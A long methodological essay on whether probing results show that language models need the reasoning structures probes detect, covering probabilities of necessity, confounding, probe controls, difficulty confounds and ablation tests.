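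max[0, P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y′|x′)] / P(y|x).

Counting gives the same bounds. In the balanced set, 425 of the 500 answers with the structure were correct, and if there is no confounding, 75 of the 500 would have been correct without it. If those 75 are all among the 425, the other 350 needed the structure, and PN is 350/425, or about 0.82. If they are instead the 75 that the model got wrong with the structure, none of the 425 would have been correct without it, and PN is 1. The counts don't show how many of the 75 are among the 425, so PN could be anywhere from about 0.82 to 1.

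In each of the other two sets, PN has only one possible value. In the never-without set, no answer would have been correct without the structure, so PN is 1. In the always-with set, all 500 answers were correct with the structure, and 171 of them would also have been correct without it. The other 329 needed it, so PN is 329/500, or about 0.66.

Pearl also defined a probability of sufficiency. This is the share of wrong answers given without the structure that would have been correct with it. It is 0.66 in the never-without set and 1 in the always-with set.

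The range for the balanced set shrinks to a single value, 0.82, if we also assume that the structure never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It isn't obviously true of language models, because a model that works through a reasoning tree badly could miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly from memory.

On true-or-false questions, such as those in ProofWriter, PN understates how much a model depends on the structure, because the model can guess correctly without it. A model that is always right with the structure and can only guess without it depends entirely on the structure, but its PN is 0.5 because guessing would still get half of the answers right.

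Probing scores are also graded, whereas these formulas require binary values. A researcher could call the structure present whenever S_P2 exceeds some cutoff, but PN would then depend on the cutoff. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) avoids the cutoff by deriving bounds for causes and effects with more than two values.

### Confounding

These calculations depend heavily on the no-confounding assumption. Suppose 500 of the questions in the never-without set are easy and 500 are hard, and the structure forms only on the easy ones. The model doesn't use the structure, and answers 329 of the easy questions correctly from memory and none of the hard ones. Removing the structure would change no answers, so PN is 0. If the model had instead used the structure to reach those 329 answers, PN would be 1, but the counts would still be 329 correct answers with the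 structure and 0 without it.

Confounding can also make the structure look less necessary than it is. In the always-with set, the model could have memorised all 171 questions that it answered correctly without the structure, and none of the other 500. All 500 of those answers could then have depended on the structure, which would make PN 1 instead of 0.66. Tian and Pearl prove that if we have only observed the system and can't rule out confounding, the data are consistent with any PN from 0 to 1. Assuming monotonicity doesn't narrow that range.

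Measuring the confounder does help. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, derives narrower bounds for studies that record other features of each case. For a language model, such a feature could be the difficulty of the question. Suppose the balanced set breaks down like this:

| Questions | Correct, structure detected | Correct, structure not detected |
|---|---|---|
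| Easy | 400 of 400 | 55 of 100 |
| Hard | 25 of 100 | 20 of 400 |

The model answers 55 per cent of easy questions correctly when the structure is absent. If easy questions with and without the structure don't differ in any other way, 220 of the 400 with it would have been correct anyway and 180 needed it. For hard questions the rate without the structure is 5 per cent, so 5 of the 100 with it would have been correct anyway, and between 20 and 25 of the 25 correct answers needed it. In total, between 200 and 205 of the 425 correct answers needed the structure, a PN of 0.47 or 0.48. From the totals alone, PN had appeared to be at least 0.82. That figure was too high because the structure appeared mostly on easy questions, which the model could often answer without it.

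An experiment can help even more. In an example by Tian and Pearl, a court has to decide whether a drug killed a man who chose to take it. Combining data from a randomised trial with data from outside it shows that the drug did kill him, though each source alone seems to suggest otherwise. In the trial, 16 of 1,000 people given the drug died, against 14 of 1,000 who were not given it, so the drug seems to make little difference. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, against 28 of 1,000 who declined it, so the drug seems protective.

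The trial implies that 28 people in a population of 2,000 would die without the drug. All 28 are among the people who declined it, so nobody who chose it would have died without it, and the drug caused both deaths in that group. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but the logic holds in general.

The same combination works for published ablation results that give only average accuracies. Suppose the model gets 400 of the 1,000 questions in the balanced set right after an ablation that removes the structure. The 75 correct answers without the structure stay correct because there was nothing to remove, so 325 of the 500 questions that had the structure are still answered correctly. The ablation must have made at least 100 of the original 425 correct answers wrong. It could have made up to 175 wrong if it also corrected all 75 wrong answers to those 500 questions. PN is therefore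 between 0.24 and 0.41 whatever the confounding, which rules out a PN of 0.82 or more.

### Seeing, changing and rerunning

The range from 0 to 1 is an instance of a more general limit. Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, which Bareinboim and colleagues associate with seeing, doing and imagining in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). The first layer concerns which things occur together, such as whether answers with a clear tree are more often correct. The second concerns the effect of changing something, such as whether accuracy falls when we remove the tree. The third, to which PN belongs, concerns what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already settled, such as whether a particular correct answer would have been wrong without the tree.

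According to the causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one layer is almost never enough to answer questions at the layer above. Here "almost never" means that if we drew a system of causes at random from any smooth distribution over such systems, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

For any system, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to changes. If the variables in the original system depend on each other, for example, the second system can make all of them depend on one hidden common cause instead. No amount of observational data would distinguish the two, so a larger sample than Hou and colleagues' would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show whether the reasoning structure is necessary for accuracy.

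The theorem still allows researchers to draw causal conclusions from observations if they also know something about how the system works. An adage in the field for this requirement is "no causes-in, no causes-out". The no-confounding assumption is knowledge of this kind.

More of this knowledge is available for language models than for most systems. The theorem applies to investigators who have only the data that a system produces. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who has the mechanisms can simulate them to answer any causal question. They contrast this with patients who died without a treatment. No experiment can show whether the treatment would have saved those patients, since nobody can revive them to test it.

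*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a neural network as a causal system with no internal randomness, so the same input and the same change always give the same result. A researcher with access to a model's parameters can therefore find PN for a particular ablation by rerunning, with the ablation, every question where the structure was present and the answer was correct. PN is the fraction of those answers that become wrong. No bounds are needed, and confounding doesn't matter, because each question is compared with itself.

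But the count is only as reliable as the ablation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, also place necessity in the third layer, but they hold that claims in this layer "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They accept that a rerun shows what a given change would have done to a given answer, so their position is compatible with the argument from reruns. They object to inferring a claim about a mechanism from that result alone, because such a claim also requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed.

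The phrase "without the reasoning tree" doesn't specify which activations to overwrite or what to replace them with. A researcher might use zeros or values from another question, and the two reruns might give different answers. Each rerun would show exactly what the model outputs after that replacement, but perhaps at most one would show what it outputs without the tree.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the layer of the evidence with the layer that the wording implied. In about half of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the evidence supported. They inferred the implied layer from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use without any causal meaning, so the figure measures ambiguity more than error.

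Hou and colleagues' wording varies in the same way. They conclude from the correlation that LLaMA is more likely to be right when the probe detects the steps, which is a well-supported first-layer claim. In their introduction, they write that the findings "highlight the significance of accurately capturing the reasoning process" for performance, which readers could easily take to mean that the model needs the process.

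### When the probe makes mistakes

The calculations so far assumed that the probe correctly identified which cases had the structure. Suppose instead that the structure is necessary for a correct answer and the probe sometimes misses it. The structure is present in 700 of 1,000 cases, and the model answers 90 per cent of those correctly and none of the others. The probe detects the structure in 90 per cent of the cases that have it and raises no false alarms.

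The probe then detects the structure in 630 cases and misses it in 70. Of the 370 cases with no detection, 300 lack the structure, and the model gets them all wrong. The other 70 have it, and the model gets 63 of them right. Accuracy without detection is therefore 63/370, or 17 per cent.

Anyone who treated "not detected" as "absent" would conclude that the model has some other way to reach the answer. Tian and Pearl's bounds would then put the probability of necessity (PN) between 0.81 and 0.92, which excludes the true value of 1. The bounds are valid, but they would describe whether detecting the structure is necessary for accuracy, and a model doesn't need a probe to detect its structure in order to answer correctly.

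False alarms instead make the structure look less sufficient than it is. If the probe also detected the structure in 30 of the 300 cases that lack it, accuracy in the cases where it detects the structure would drop from 90 to 86 per cent.

A probe can also make a structure look necessary when it isn't. Jin and Rinard (2024) point out in *Latent Causal Probing* that a trained probe's score reflects both what the language model encodes and what the probe has learned about the task. If the activations preserve enough of the question, a powerful probe could compute the reasoning tree itself. It would probably do best on simple questions, which the model also tends to get right, so its score would correlate with accuracy even if the model had no tree.

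Jin and Rinard used two probes to separate the language model's contribution to a probe's accuracy from the probe's own. Their model was trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid, and each training text showed only the robot's first and last positions. To test whether the model's activations contained the positions in between, they trained one probe to predict the real positions and another to predict the positions that would result if the commands had different meanings. The model had never encountered the altered meanings, so the second probe's score shows roughly how much a probe can learn on its own. The first probe's score counts as evidence about the model only if it is higher than the second's, and the comparison is fair only if the altered positions are at least as easy for a probe to learn as the real ones.

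### What varies between the data points

Hou and colleagues also report accuracy and probing scores for each number of statements on ProofWriter and each value of k on the number task, so we can correlate accuracy with probing scores across either set of values instead of across random samples of questions.

| What varies | Data points | Accuracy and S_P1 | Accuracy and S_P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of questions (few-shot LLaMA, as reported) | 2,048 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
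| Number of statements (few-shot LLaMA, depth 1) | 6 for S_P1, 7 for S_P2 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| k (finetuned GPT-2) | 8 for S_P1, 7 for S_P2 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Accuracy correlates mainly with S_P2, the order of the steps, across random samples, but mainly with S_P1, the choice of useful statements, when the number of statements and k vary. These results are compatible. Adding useless statements makes the useful ones harder for both LLaMA and the probe to find, so accuracy and S_P1 fall together. Each random sample has roughly the same mix of short and long questions, which removes most of this effect and leaves other differences between questions.

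The claim that accuracy correlates with the structure is incomplete until we know what varied. Testing whether the structure is necessary requires changing it while keeping everything else the same, and none of these comparisons did that. The number of statements is an obvious possible confounder, since having more of them could lower both accuracy and the probing score without either affecting the other.

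The correlations across numbers of statements are also fragile. The 0.81 includes the two-statement questions, whose perfect S_P2 is uninformative, and it drops to 0.77 without them. Between 12 and 24 statements, S_P2 rises from 77.6 to 80.3 per cent while accuracy falls from 90.5 to 86.1, and the correlation across those four rows is −0.90. Averages also tend to correlate more closely than the individual cases behind them, because much of the variation between cases cancels out. I would not read much into the exact size of a correlation between six averages, but the change in which score has the higher correlation is large enough to take seriously.

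Finetuned LLaMA answered every question correctly, so its accuracy doesn't vary and can't correlate with anything. It may still depend on the structure for every answer.

The 2,048 samples also provide less evidence than 2,048 independent observations would. Hou and colleagues used 1,024 randomly chosen test questions for their probing analysis. If the samples came from a pool of that size, with an average of 96 questions in each, every question appeared in about 192 samples. The usual formula for the standard error of a correlation, (1 − r²)/√(n − 1), gives 0.01 if we count each sample as an observation. With a million samples it would give 0.0005, even if LLaMA had answered no new questions. More samples would measure the correlation within the pool more precisely, but testing whether it holds outside the pool requires new questions.

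Hou and colleagues had a reason to use groups, because macro-F1 isn't a plain average over questions and makes little sense for a single question. If accuracy and S_P2 were both plain averages, the correlation across random samples would be about the same as across single questions, and sampling would add nothing. Groups with no questions in common would have avoided the repetition, but a pool of 1,024 yields only about ten groups of 96.

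### Looking for an empty corner

Management researchers have a similar problem when they ask whether a company needs some condition, such as a skilled workforce, to do well. In 2016 Jan Dul proposed necessary condition analysis, in which the analyst ignores the overall trend and looks for missing cases. The analyst plots the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If a good outcome requires a high level of the condition, the upper left corner of the plot, where cases with a good outcome and a low level would appear, will be empty. In the invented sets, this corner corresponds to correct answers without detected structure, and it is empty only in the never-without set.

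The analyst measures the corner by drawing a ceiling along the upper edge of the points and dividing the empty area above it by the whole area in which points could lie. The result runs from 0 to 1. Dul suggested calling a result of 0.1 or more medium, 0.3 or more large, and 0.5 or more very large.

The ProofWriter results show how this can go wrong. For few-shot LLaMA, the six rows with an S_P1 give a very large effect of 0.51 with a stepped ceiling, so a high S_P1 would seem necessary for high accuracy. But finetuned LLaMA reaches 100 per cent accuracy with an S_P1 of only 16, which falls in the empty corner of low S_P1 and high accuracy. Adding its six rows reduces the effect to 0.15. Dul's method is meant for individual cases, so these figures for averages are only an illustration. The corner was empty because few-shot LLaMA happened to have no such cases, and finetuning the same model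 produced some.

Checking whether the model ever answers correctly without the structure is as open to confounding as a correlation is. If the structure forms on all the easy questions and no others, and the model answers only easy questions correctly, every correct answer will come with the structure even if the model never uses it. The check is also more sensitive to measurement error than a correlation, because if the probe misses the structure in just a few correct answers, the structure can appear unnecessary.

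### Uses of a correlation

Some uses of the correlation, such as finding errors, don't require the structure to be necessary. Suppose someone has time to check 500 of the model's 1,000 answers and picks those with no detected structure. They would find all 329 errors in the always-with set, 425 of 500 in the balanced set, and 500 of 671 in the never-without set. The share found is largest in the always-with set, where PN is lowest if there is no confounding. Finding errors this way does require the new questions to resemble the old ones, and Joshi and colleagues cite work in which probes failed when the data changed.

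A correlation can also help researchers decide what to test, because a large model has too many components to ablate every combination. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, studied models that answer questions about images. They ranked the words in a model's vocabulary by how strongly an internal state pointed to each, and treated a concept as readable if its name came near the top. They then altered the parts of the state associated with the readable concepts, which could redirect the model's answers to multi-step questions. They also mention earlier work in which such models answered incorrectly even though the information they needed was still readable.

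Observations can count against necessity if the probe rarely misses the structure. If the structure were necessary in the always-with set, it would have to be present in all 171 correct answers where the probe found nothing. Even if all 500 detections were genuine, the probe would have missed at least 171 of 671 structures, or 25 per cent. In the balanced set, it would have missed at least 75 of 575, or 13 per cent. If the probe were known to miss only 5 per cent, these results would refute the claim in both sets without anyone changing the model. The miss rate is hard to measure for a model like LLaMA because researchers need cases where they already know by other means that the structure is present.

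## Checking that the probe reads reasoning and not format or difficulty

A probe can score high because the model reasons along the tree, but also because the probe learned the task itself, the model stores information it doesn't use, the labels coincide with some feature of the text, or the questions are easy. Researchers can test for each of these other explanations without altering the model, usually by changing the labels, the training data or the comparison. They can also check whether the activations they probed come from the run that produced the answer.

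### Memorisation by the probe

Jin and Rinard used altered robot commands to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) had proposed a simpler test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model released in 2018. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each distinct word is given a random tag. If "cat" is given the adverb tag, it keeps that tag in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

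| Probe | Real tags, % correct | Random tags, % correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 internal units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 internal units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, did as well on the real tags as the large network. But the large network also got 92.8 per cent of the random tags right, so its score on the real ones is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking it to ten units barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags and removed much of the memorisation. When the task was to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, the large network did slightly better with random labels (93.0 per cent) than with real ones (92.3 per cent).

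Selectivity can disagree with the untrained-model baseline that Hou and colleagues used. Hewitt and Liang also passed ELMo's word representations through an untrained network and probed the result. The large probe scored 97.1 per cent on the untrained network and 97.0 per cent on ELMo's second layer. Hou and colleagues' formula would give the layer a score just below zero, as if it had learned nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 8.8 on the trained layer and 1.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied mainly on recognising individual words in the untrained network and less so in the trained layer.

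Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline in their 2026 survey, though the design has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that giving each word a fixed random tag doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has only one tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74 per cent of the random tags right, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations can't contain the information for a random task. They can, because the random tag depends only on the word, which the activations usually reveal. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*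 (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity.

A control for a reasoning probe should match whatever cue the probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that cue is position in the model's written reasoning. The probes predict whether an activation from that reasoning will lead to success when researchers copy it into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the success and failure labels among activations at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat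 this control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Memorisation is a minor worry for Hou and colleagues' probe. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its labelled examples, but this one receives only 12 or 19 averaged attention weights per statement. These provide little information for identifying the statement, let alone working out the tree.

### Information the model cannot use

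Even if the probe has learned nothing by itself, the model may not use the information that the probe finds. Belinkov illustrates this with an experiment from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020).

The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected the 69,652 pairs, out of about 393,000 in the training data, in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Since the tense never varies in this set, it can't help a model choose between the three answers. They trained one model on these pairs and another on a random selection of the same size, then probed both for tense using new sentences in the present and the past. The verbs in the probe's test sentences did not occur in its training sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising verbs. They repeated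 the procedure for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for whether the object was.

The results below are for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
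| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

In three other kinds of model, the gap never exceeded 3 points. Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, which other researchers had already trained on a large body of text. When the same network started from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, which was still above chance and about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

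Ravichander and colleagues got a cleaner result from an artificial task in which a model decided whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, always after the first letter, so that it had no bearing on the answer. The model solved the task perfectly, but a separate classifier could still tell from its activations whether a string contained a "c" about 90 per cent of the time. Smaller models solved the task equally well but encoded the "c" less clearly, so spare capacity may partly explain why models keep useless information.

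These were small models by current standards, and tense is much simpler than a reasoning tree, but the same design can be applied to reasoning trees. Hou and colleagues finetuned one copy of GPT-2 to output the smallest number, a task that doesn't require separating the five smallest from the rest. If a probe found the five smallest as clearly in that copy as in the copy trained for k = 5, S_P1 would mostly be measuring a general sensitivity to size. The comparison between pretrained and finetuned GPT-2 doesn't show whether the pattern is specific to the k that the copy was trained for.

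### Labels that coincide with format

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether Qwen3-14B, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model, represents three types of reasoning differently. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of a set of observations. They took 250 questions for each type from a dataset associated with it: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, the harder part of ARC for induction, and αNLI for abduction. A linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt identified the type with 100 per cent accuracy at layer 32 of 40.

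Since each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, the probe may only have identified the dataset. The three datasets differ in subject and vocabulary, and αNLI offers two possible answers while the others offer four. Sahoo and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicted the activations from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its accuracy was about 33.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. They concluded that format accounts for all of the separation between the types.

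The conclusion is too strong, because each reasoning type in this data has its own dataset. Suppose an activation takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on deductive questions and 11, 12 and 13 on inductive ones. A regression on dataset predicts the averages, 2 and 12, and subtracting them leaves −1, 0 and 1 for both types. A linear probe can then no longer tell the types apart, whether the original difference came from vocabulary or from two different ways of reasoning. The fall to chance was therefore close to inevitable. Because the data cannot separate format from reasoning, the 100 per cent accuracy is not evidence of distinct reasoning types, but the fall to chance doesn't show that format explains everything.

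Sahoo and colleagues concede in their limitations that the regression may have removed genuine signal. They suggest a milder version that removes only the number of options and the response length, and leave it to future work. One of their other results already limits what it could find. The probe remained nearly perfect on the two datasets with four options, so it doesn't depend on the number of options. (They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3 per cent. This is puzzling, since it could recognise every αNLI question and guess between the other two datasets, which would give about 67.)

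Sahoo and colleagues also compared Qwen3's written answers with short descriptions of the three reasoning types. The closest description was of the intended type 42.5 per cent of the time, not far above chance, which suggests that the model reasons in much the same way on all three datasets. This comparison doesn't rely on the regression, but it does depend on how well a few hand-written sentences capture each type. A better test would use questions of several types from a single dataset, and they propose using the subtypes in LogiQA.

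S_P2 has a similar problem, even though Hou and colleagues used a single dataset at a time. At depth 1 on ProofWriter, the second classifier has to tell the fact from the rule. These differ in form, since rules often begin with "if", and in the released code they also differ in position. LLaMA could attend differently to the two kinds of sentence without combining them, and S_P2 would still be high. The untrained baseline should correct for some of the effect of position, but probably not for sentence form, because an untrained model has not learned what "if" signals.

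Running the second classifier on the useless facts and rules would test this. If it separated those just as well, S_P2 would be measuring the type of sentence and not its place in the argument. Sentence type would not explain why S_P2 is higher in samples where LLaMA is more accurate, since all the samples contain facts and rules of the same form. The explanation has to be something that varies between questions, and difficulty is the obvious candidate.

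### Difficulty

A probe that detects only which dataset a question comes from can seem to predict correct answers. Qwen3-14B correctly answered 73.2 per cent of the LogiQA questions, 93.6 per cent of the ARC questions and 91.2 per cent of the αNLI questions. Ranking all 750 questions only by the model's average accuracy on their dataset predicts which ones it got right with an AUROC of 0.69.

Differences in difficulty within a dataset can have a larger effect. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examined the claim that the activations of models that write out their reasoning reveal early on whether an attempt at a problem will succeed. Published probes predict success with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95, in some cases from the first four tokens. A probe could reach these scores by detecting which problems are hard, without detecting anything about the attempt.

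AUROC compares pairs of attempts, one correct and one wrong. Some pairs come from the same problem and others from different problems. If λ is the share from the same problem, then

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between.

Suppose a model attempts an easy problem ten times and succeeds nine times, then attempts a hard problem ten times and succeeds once. A predictor gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score. The 10 correct and 10 wrong attempts form 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt. In 18 of these pairs, both attempts are at the same problem and get equal scores, so AUROC_within is 0.5. The predictor ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly. The pooled AUROC is therefore (18 × 0.5 + 81) / 100, or 0.90, even though each score depends only on which problem was attempted.

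Any predictor that depends only on the question has an AUROC_within of exactly 0.5. If a study includes only one attempt per problem, the pooled figure contains no comparisons between attempts at the same problem, so λ is 0. The researcher can then only test whether the probe improves on a question-only baseline, which predicts success from information available before the model starts. With many attempts per problem, the researcher can measure AUROC_within directly.

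Bulut first measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt at it succeeds. In a public collection of 192,315 solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, Bulut predicted each attempt's success from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. Most problems had only one other attempt. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range reported for probes that read activations.

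A second collection contained 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems by a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Bulut reconstructed a published probe as closely as possible and applied it after the first four tokens. Across problems, its AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUROC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, and it stayed indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. The AUROC across problems fell to 0.59 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 after 32 or more. Bulut attributes the fall to the activations losing information about the problem as the model writes.

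Bulut did find some information about individual attempts by training new probes to look for it. For three of the 22 problems, a probe trained on that problem alone could predict failure from the first tokens, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the model seems to have answered without much reasoning in those attempts. These three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures, and the average effect was small.

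Bulut also ran an experiment with two small models, fixing the analysis in advance. A baseline that used the problem's difficulty level, topic and a few text features, along with the model's identity, had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding measurements from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. But the test set had only 33 attempts, and the confidence interval for the improvement ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The evidence from the 22 problems is stronger, though it comes from one model and only from mathematics.

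For Hou and colleagues' correlation of 0.71, we can work out how strong the influence of difficulty would have to be. If *A* is accuracy, *S* is S_P2 and *D* is a measure of difficulty, with signs chosen so that easier questions have higher values, the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of *D* is

r_AS·D = (r_AS − r_AD · r_SD) / √[(1 − r_AD²)(1 − r_SD²)].

*D* would reduce this correlation to zero only if it correlated at about 0.84 with both accuracy and S_P2, or more strongly with one and less strongly with the other. If it correlated at 0.5 with both, a correlation of 0.61 would remain. The number of statements in each question and the wording of its rules would give a first estimate of *D*, which the released code and data should be enough to calculate.

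### Whether the probed run is the run that answered

If a structure is necessary for a particular answer, it must be present in the run that produced that answer. But researchers often probe a different run because it is more convenient.

In *From Chains to DAGs*, Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026) extended the search for reasoning trees to graphs, in which several later steps can use the same conclusion. They used ProofWriter questions with proofs of up to five steps. In one proof, Fiona is cold, so she is green, so she is young. Being green and young makes her smart, being smart makes her red, and being green and red makes her nice. A statement's depth is its place on the longest route through the proof, from 0 for "Fiona is cold" to 5 for "Fiona is nice". One linear probe ranked the statements by depth, and another predicted the number of steps between two statements.

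In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, both probes worked best in the middle layers and improved with model size. Zhong and colleagues compared the results with three baselines on Qwen3-14B. They gave the model each statement without the facts and rules, replaced the activations with word frequencies, or shuffled the correct depths and distances. All three baselines did much worse, so the probes depend on information that the model takes from the context.

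The baselines don't rule out the possibility that the probe relies on repetition. The input consists of all the facts and rules followed by the statement to be probed, so a starting fact such as "Fiona is cold" appears twice, while a conclusion such as "Fiona is young" appears only once. A probe could use this difference to separate starting facts from conclusions. The baseline without facts and rules can't isolate this effect, because it removes the repetition along with everything else. However, repetition can't reveal the order of the conclusions, and Zhong and colleagues also report high accuracy at identifying the final one.

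Zhong and colleagues then compared the probing results with the model's answers to 1,896 questions. The model answered 804 correctly and 230 incorrectly, and did not answer the other 862 within the 1,024-token limit. Questions answered correctly scored higher than the other two groups on four measures of how well the probe recovered the graph. The groups' scores overlapped considerably, and the researchers conclude that a clearly recoverable graph is not sufficient for a correct answer. They also state that their probes measure whether information is accessible, not whether it is causally necessary.

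The probed activations and these answers came from separate runs. To answer, the model received the facts, the rules and the question, and wrote its own reasoning. For the probe, the researchers gave the model the facts, the rules and one statement from the correct proof, and repeated this for every statement in the proof. They therefore supplied "Fiona is young" even if the model never reached that conclusion when it answered. The probe's score describes how the model represents a proof that someone else worked out.

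This makes the score a question-only predictor in Bulut's sense. Zhong and colleagues let the model sample its answers at random, so it might answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The probing score would be identical both times, so it can't explain the difference. Difficulty could explain the difference between questions, since longer proofs are probably harder to put in order and also more likely to exhaust the token limit. Comparing only questions with proofs of equal length would remove part of this effect.

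Hou and colleagues' released code also uses separate runs to record the answers and the attention, with new solved examples drawn for each run. For any one question, the examples that affect the answer are therefore independent of those that affect the attention. If the published figures came from this code, the correlation of 0.71 reflects only differences between questions, apart from chance. It might still be related to reasoning, because LLaMA may reliably answer the questions on which it reliably forms the tree. But it is not evidence that LLaMA does better on a given question in the runs where the tree is clearer.

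A small change to the experiment would provide that evidence. Asking each question many times with different solved examples would produce both correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and the probe could be scored on each group. LLaMA answers in a single token, so the same run can supply both the answer and the attention weights. This comparison would hold the question's difficulty constant, though the examples could still affect both the attention and the answer.

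### A checklist for probing results

A "no" to any of these questions leaves open a simpler explanation of the score, or of its correlation with accuracy.

- Does the probe do much worse on random labels that preserve cues such as word identity and position?
- Is the structure clearer in this model than in one trained on a task where it could not help?
- Do the labels vary independently of the dataset, the form of the sentences, their order and their length?
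- Does the score predict correct answers better than the question alone does, and does it still do so across repeated attempts at the same question?
- Do the probed activations come from the run that gave the answer?

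## Removing the structure and measuring accuracy

If a probing score passes every check on this list, the structure is probably present in the run that gave the answer, but the model might have given the same answer without it. Researchers can test this by removing the structure and letting the model answer again.

### The steps of a removal test

Suppose a probe finds a reasoning tree in a model that answers 90 per cent of a set of true-or-false questions correctly. A removal test on this model has five steps.

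1. Find the layers, token positions and directions from which the probe reads the tree.
2. Overwrite the activations along those directions while the model answers the questions.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations to confirm that the tree is gone. The old probe reads only the directions that the experimenter has just overwritten, so it would miss a second copy.
4. Measure the model's accuracy.
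5. Go back to the unaltered model, remove an equally large random part of its activations and measure accuracy again.

If accuracy is 60 per cent in step 4 and 85 per cent in step 5, general damage accounts for about 5 points of the 30-point drop, and the other 25 are specific to the tree.

"Equally large" can refer to the number of directions removed or to how much the activations change. The two can differ a lot, because removing 16 directions along which the activations are close to zero changes almost nothing. Hou and colleagues compared different sets of attention heads when they pruned GPT-2, but they skipped the third step.

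Removing the structure tests whether it is necessary for accuracy. To test whether it is sufficient, the experimenter takes a run in which the model answers incorrectly, copies in the structure from a successful run, and checks whether the answer becomes correct. A third kind of experiment, often called steering, adds a vector along the probe's direction to the activations, but it doesn't directly test necessity or sufficiency.

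A small addition to a number stored inside a model may have no effect on its answers even when the model depends on that number completely. Suppose a model stores 5 when the answer is yes and −5 when it is no, and outputs yes if the number is above zero. Adding 1 gives 6 and −4, so no answer changes. Setting the number to zero makes all the answers the same, and accuracy drops to chance. A large addition can wrongly suggest that the model depends on a part that plays little role in normal runs, because it can change answers through that part.

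### Erasing what a linear probe can read

Subtracting the part of an activation *x* that lies along a linear probe's direction is called projection. If *w* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the result is

x′ = x − (w · x)w.

One projection is often not enough. Suppose the activations are (1, 1, 4) for yes and (−1, −1, 4) for no, and the probe reads only the first number. The projection gives (0, 1, 4) and (0, −1, 4), and a new probe can read the property from the second number. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore repeats the procedure. It trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and stops when a new probe does no better than guessing. If the columns of *W* are the directions found, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the result is

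x′ = (I − WWᵀ)x,

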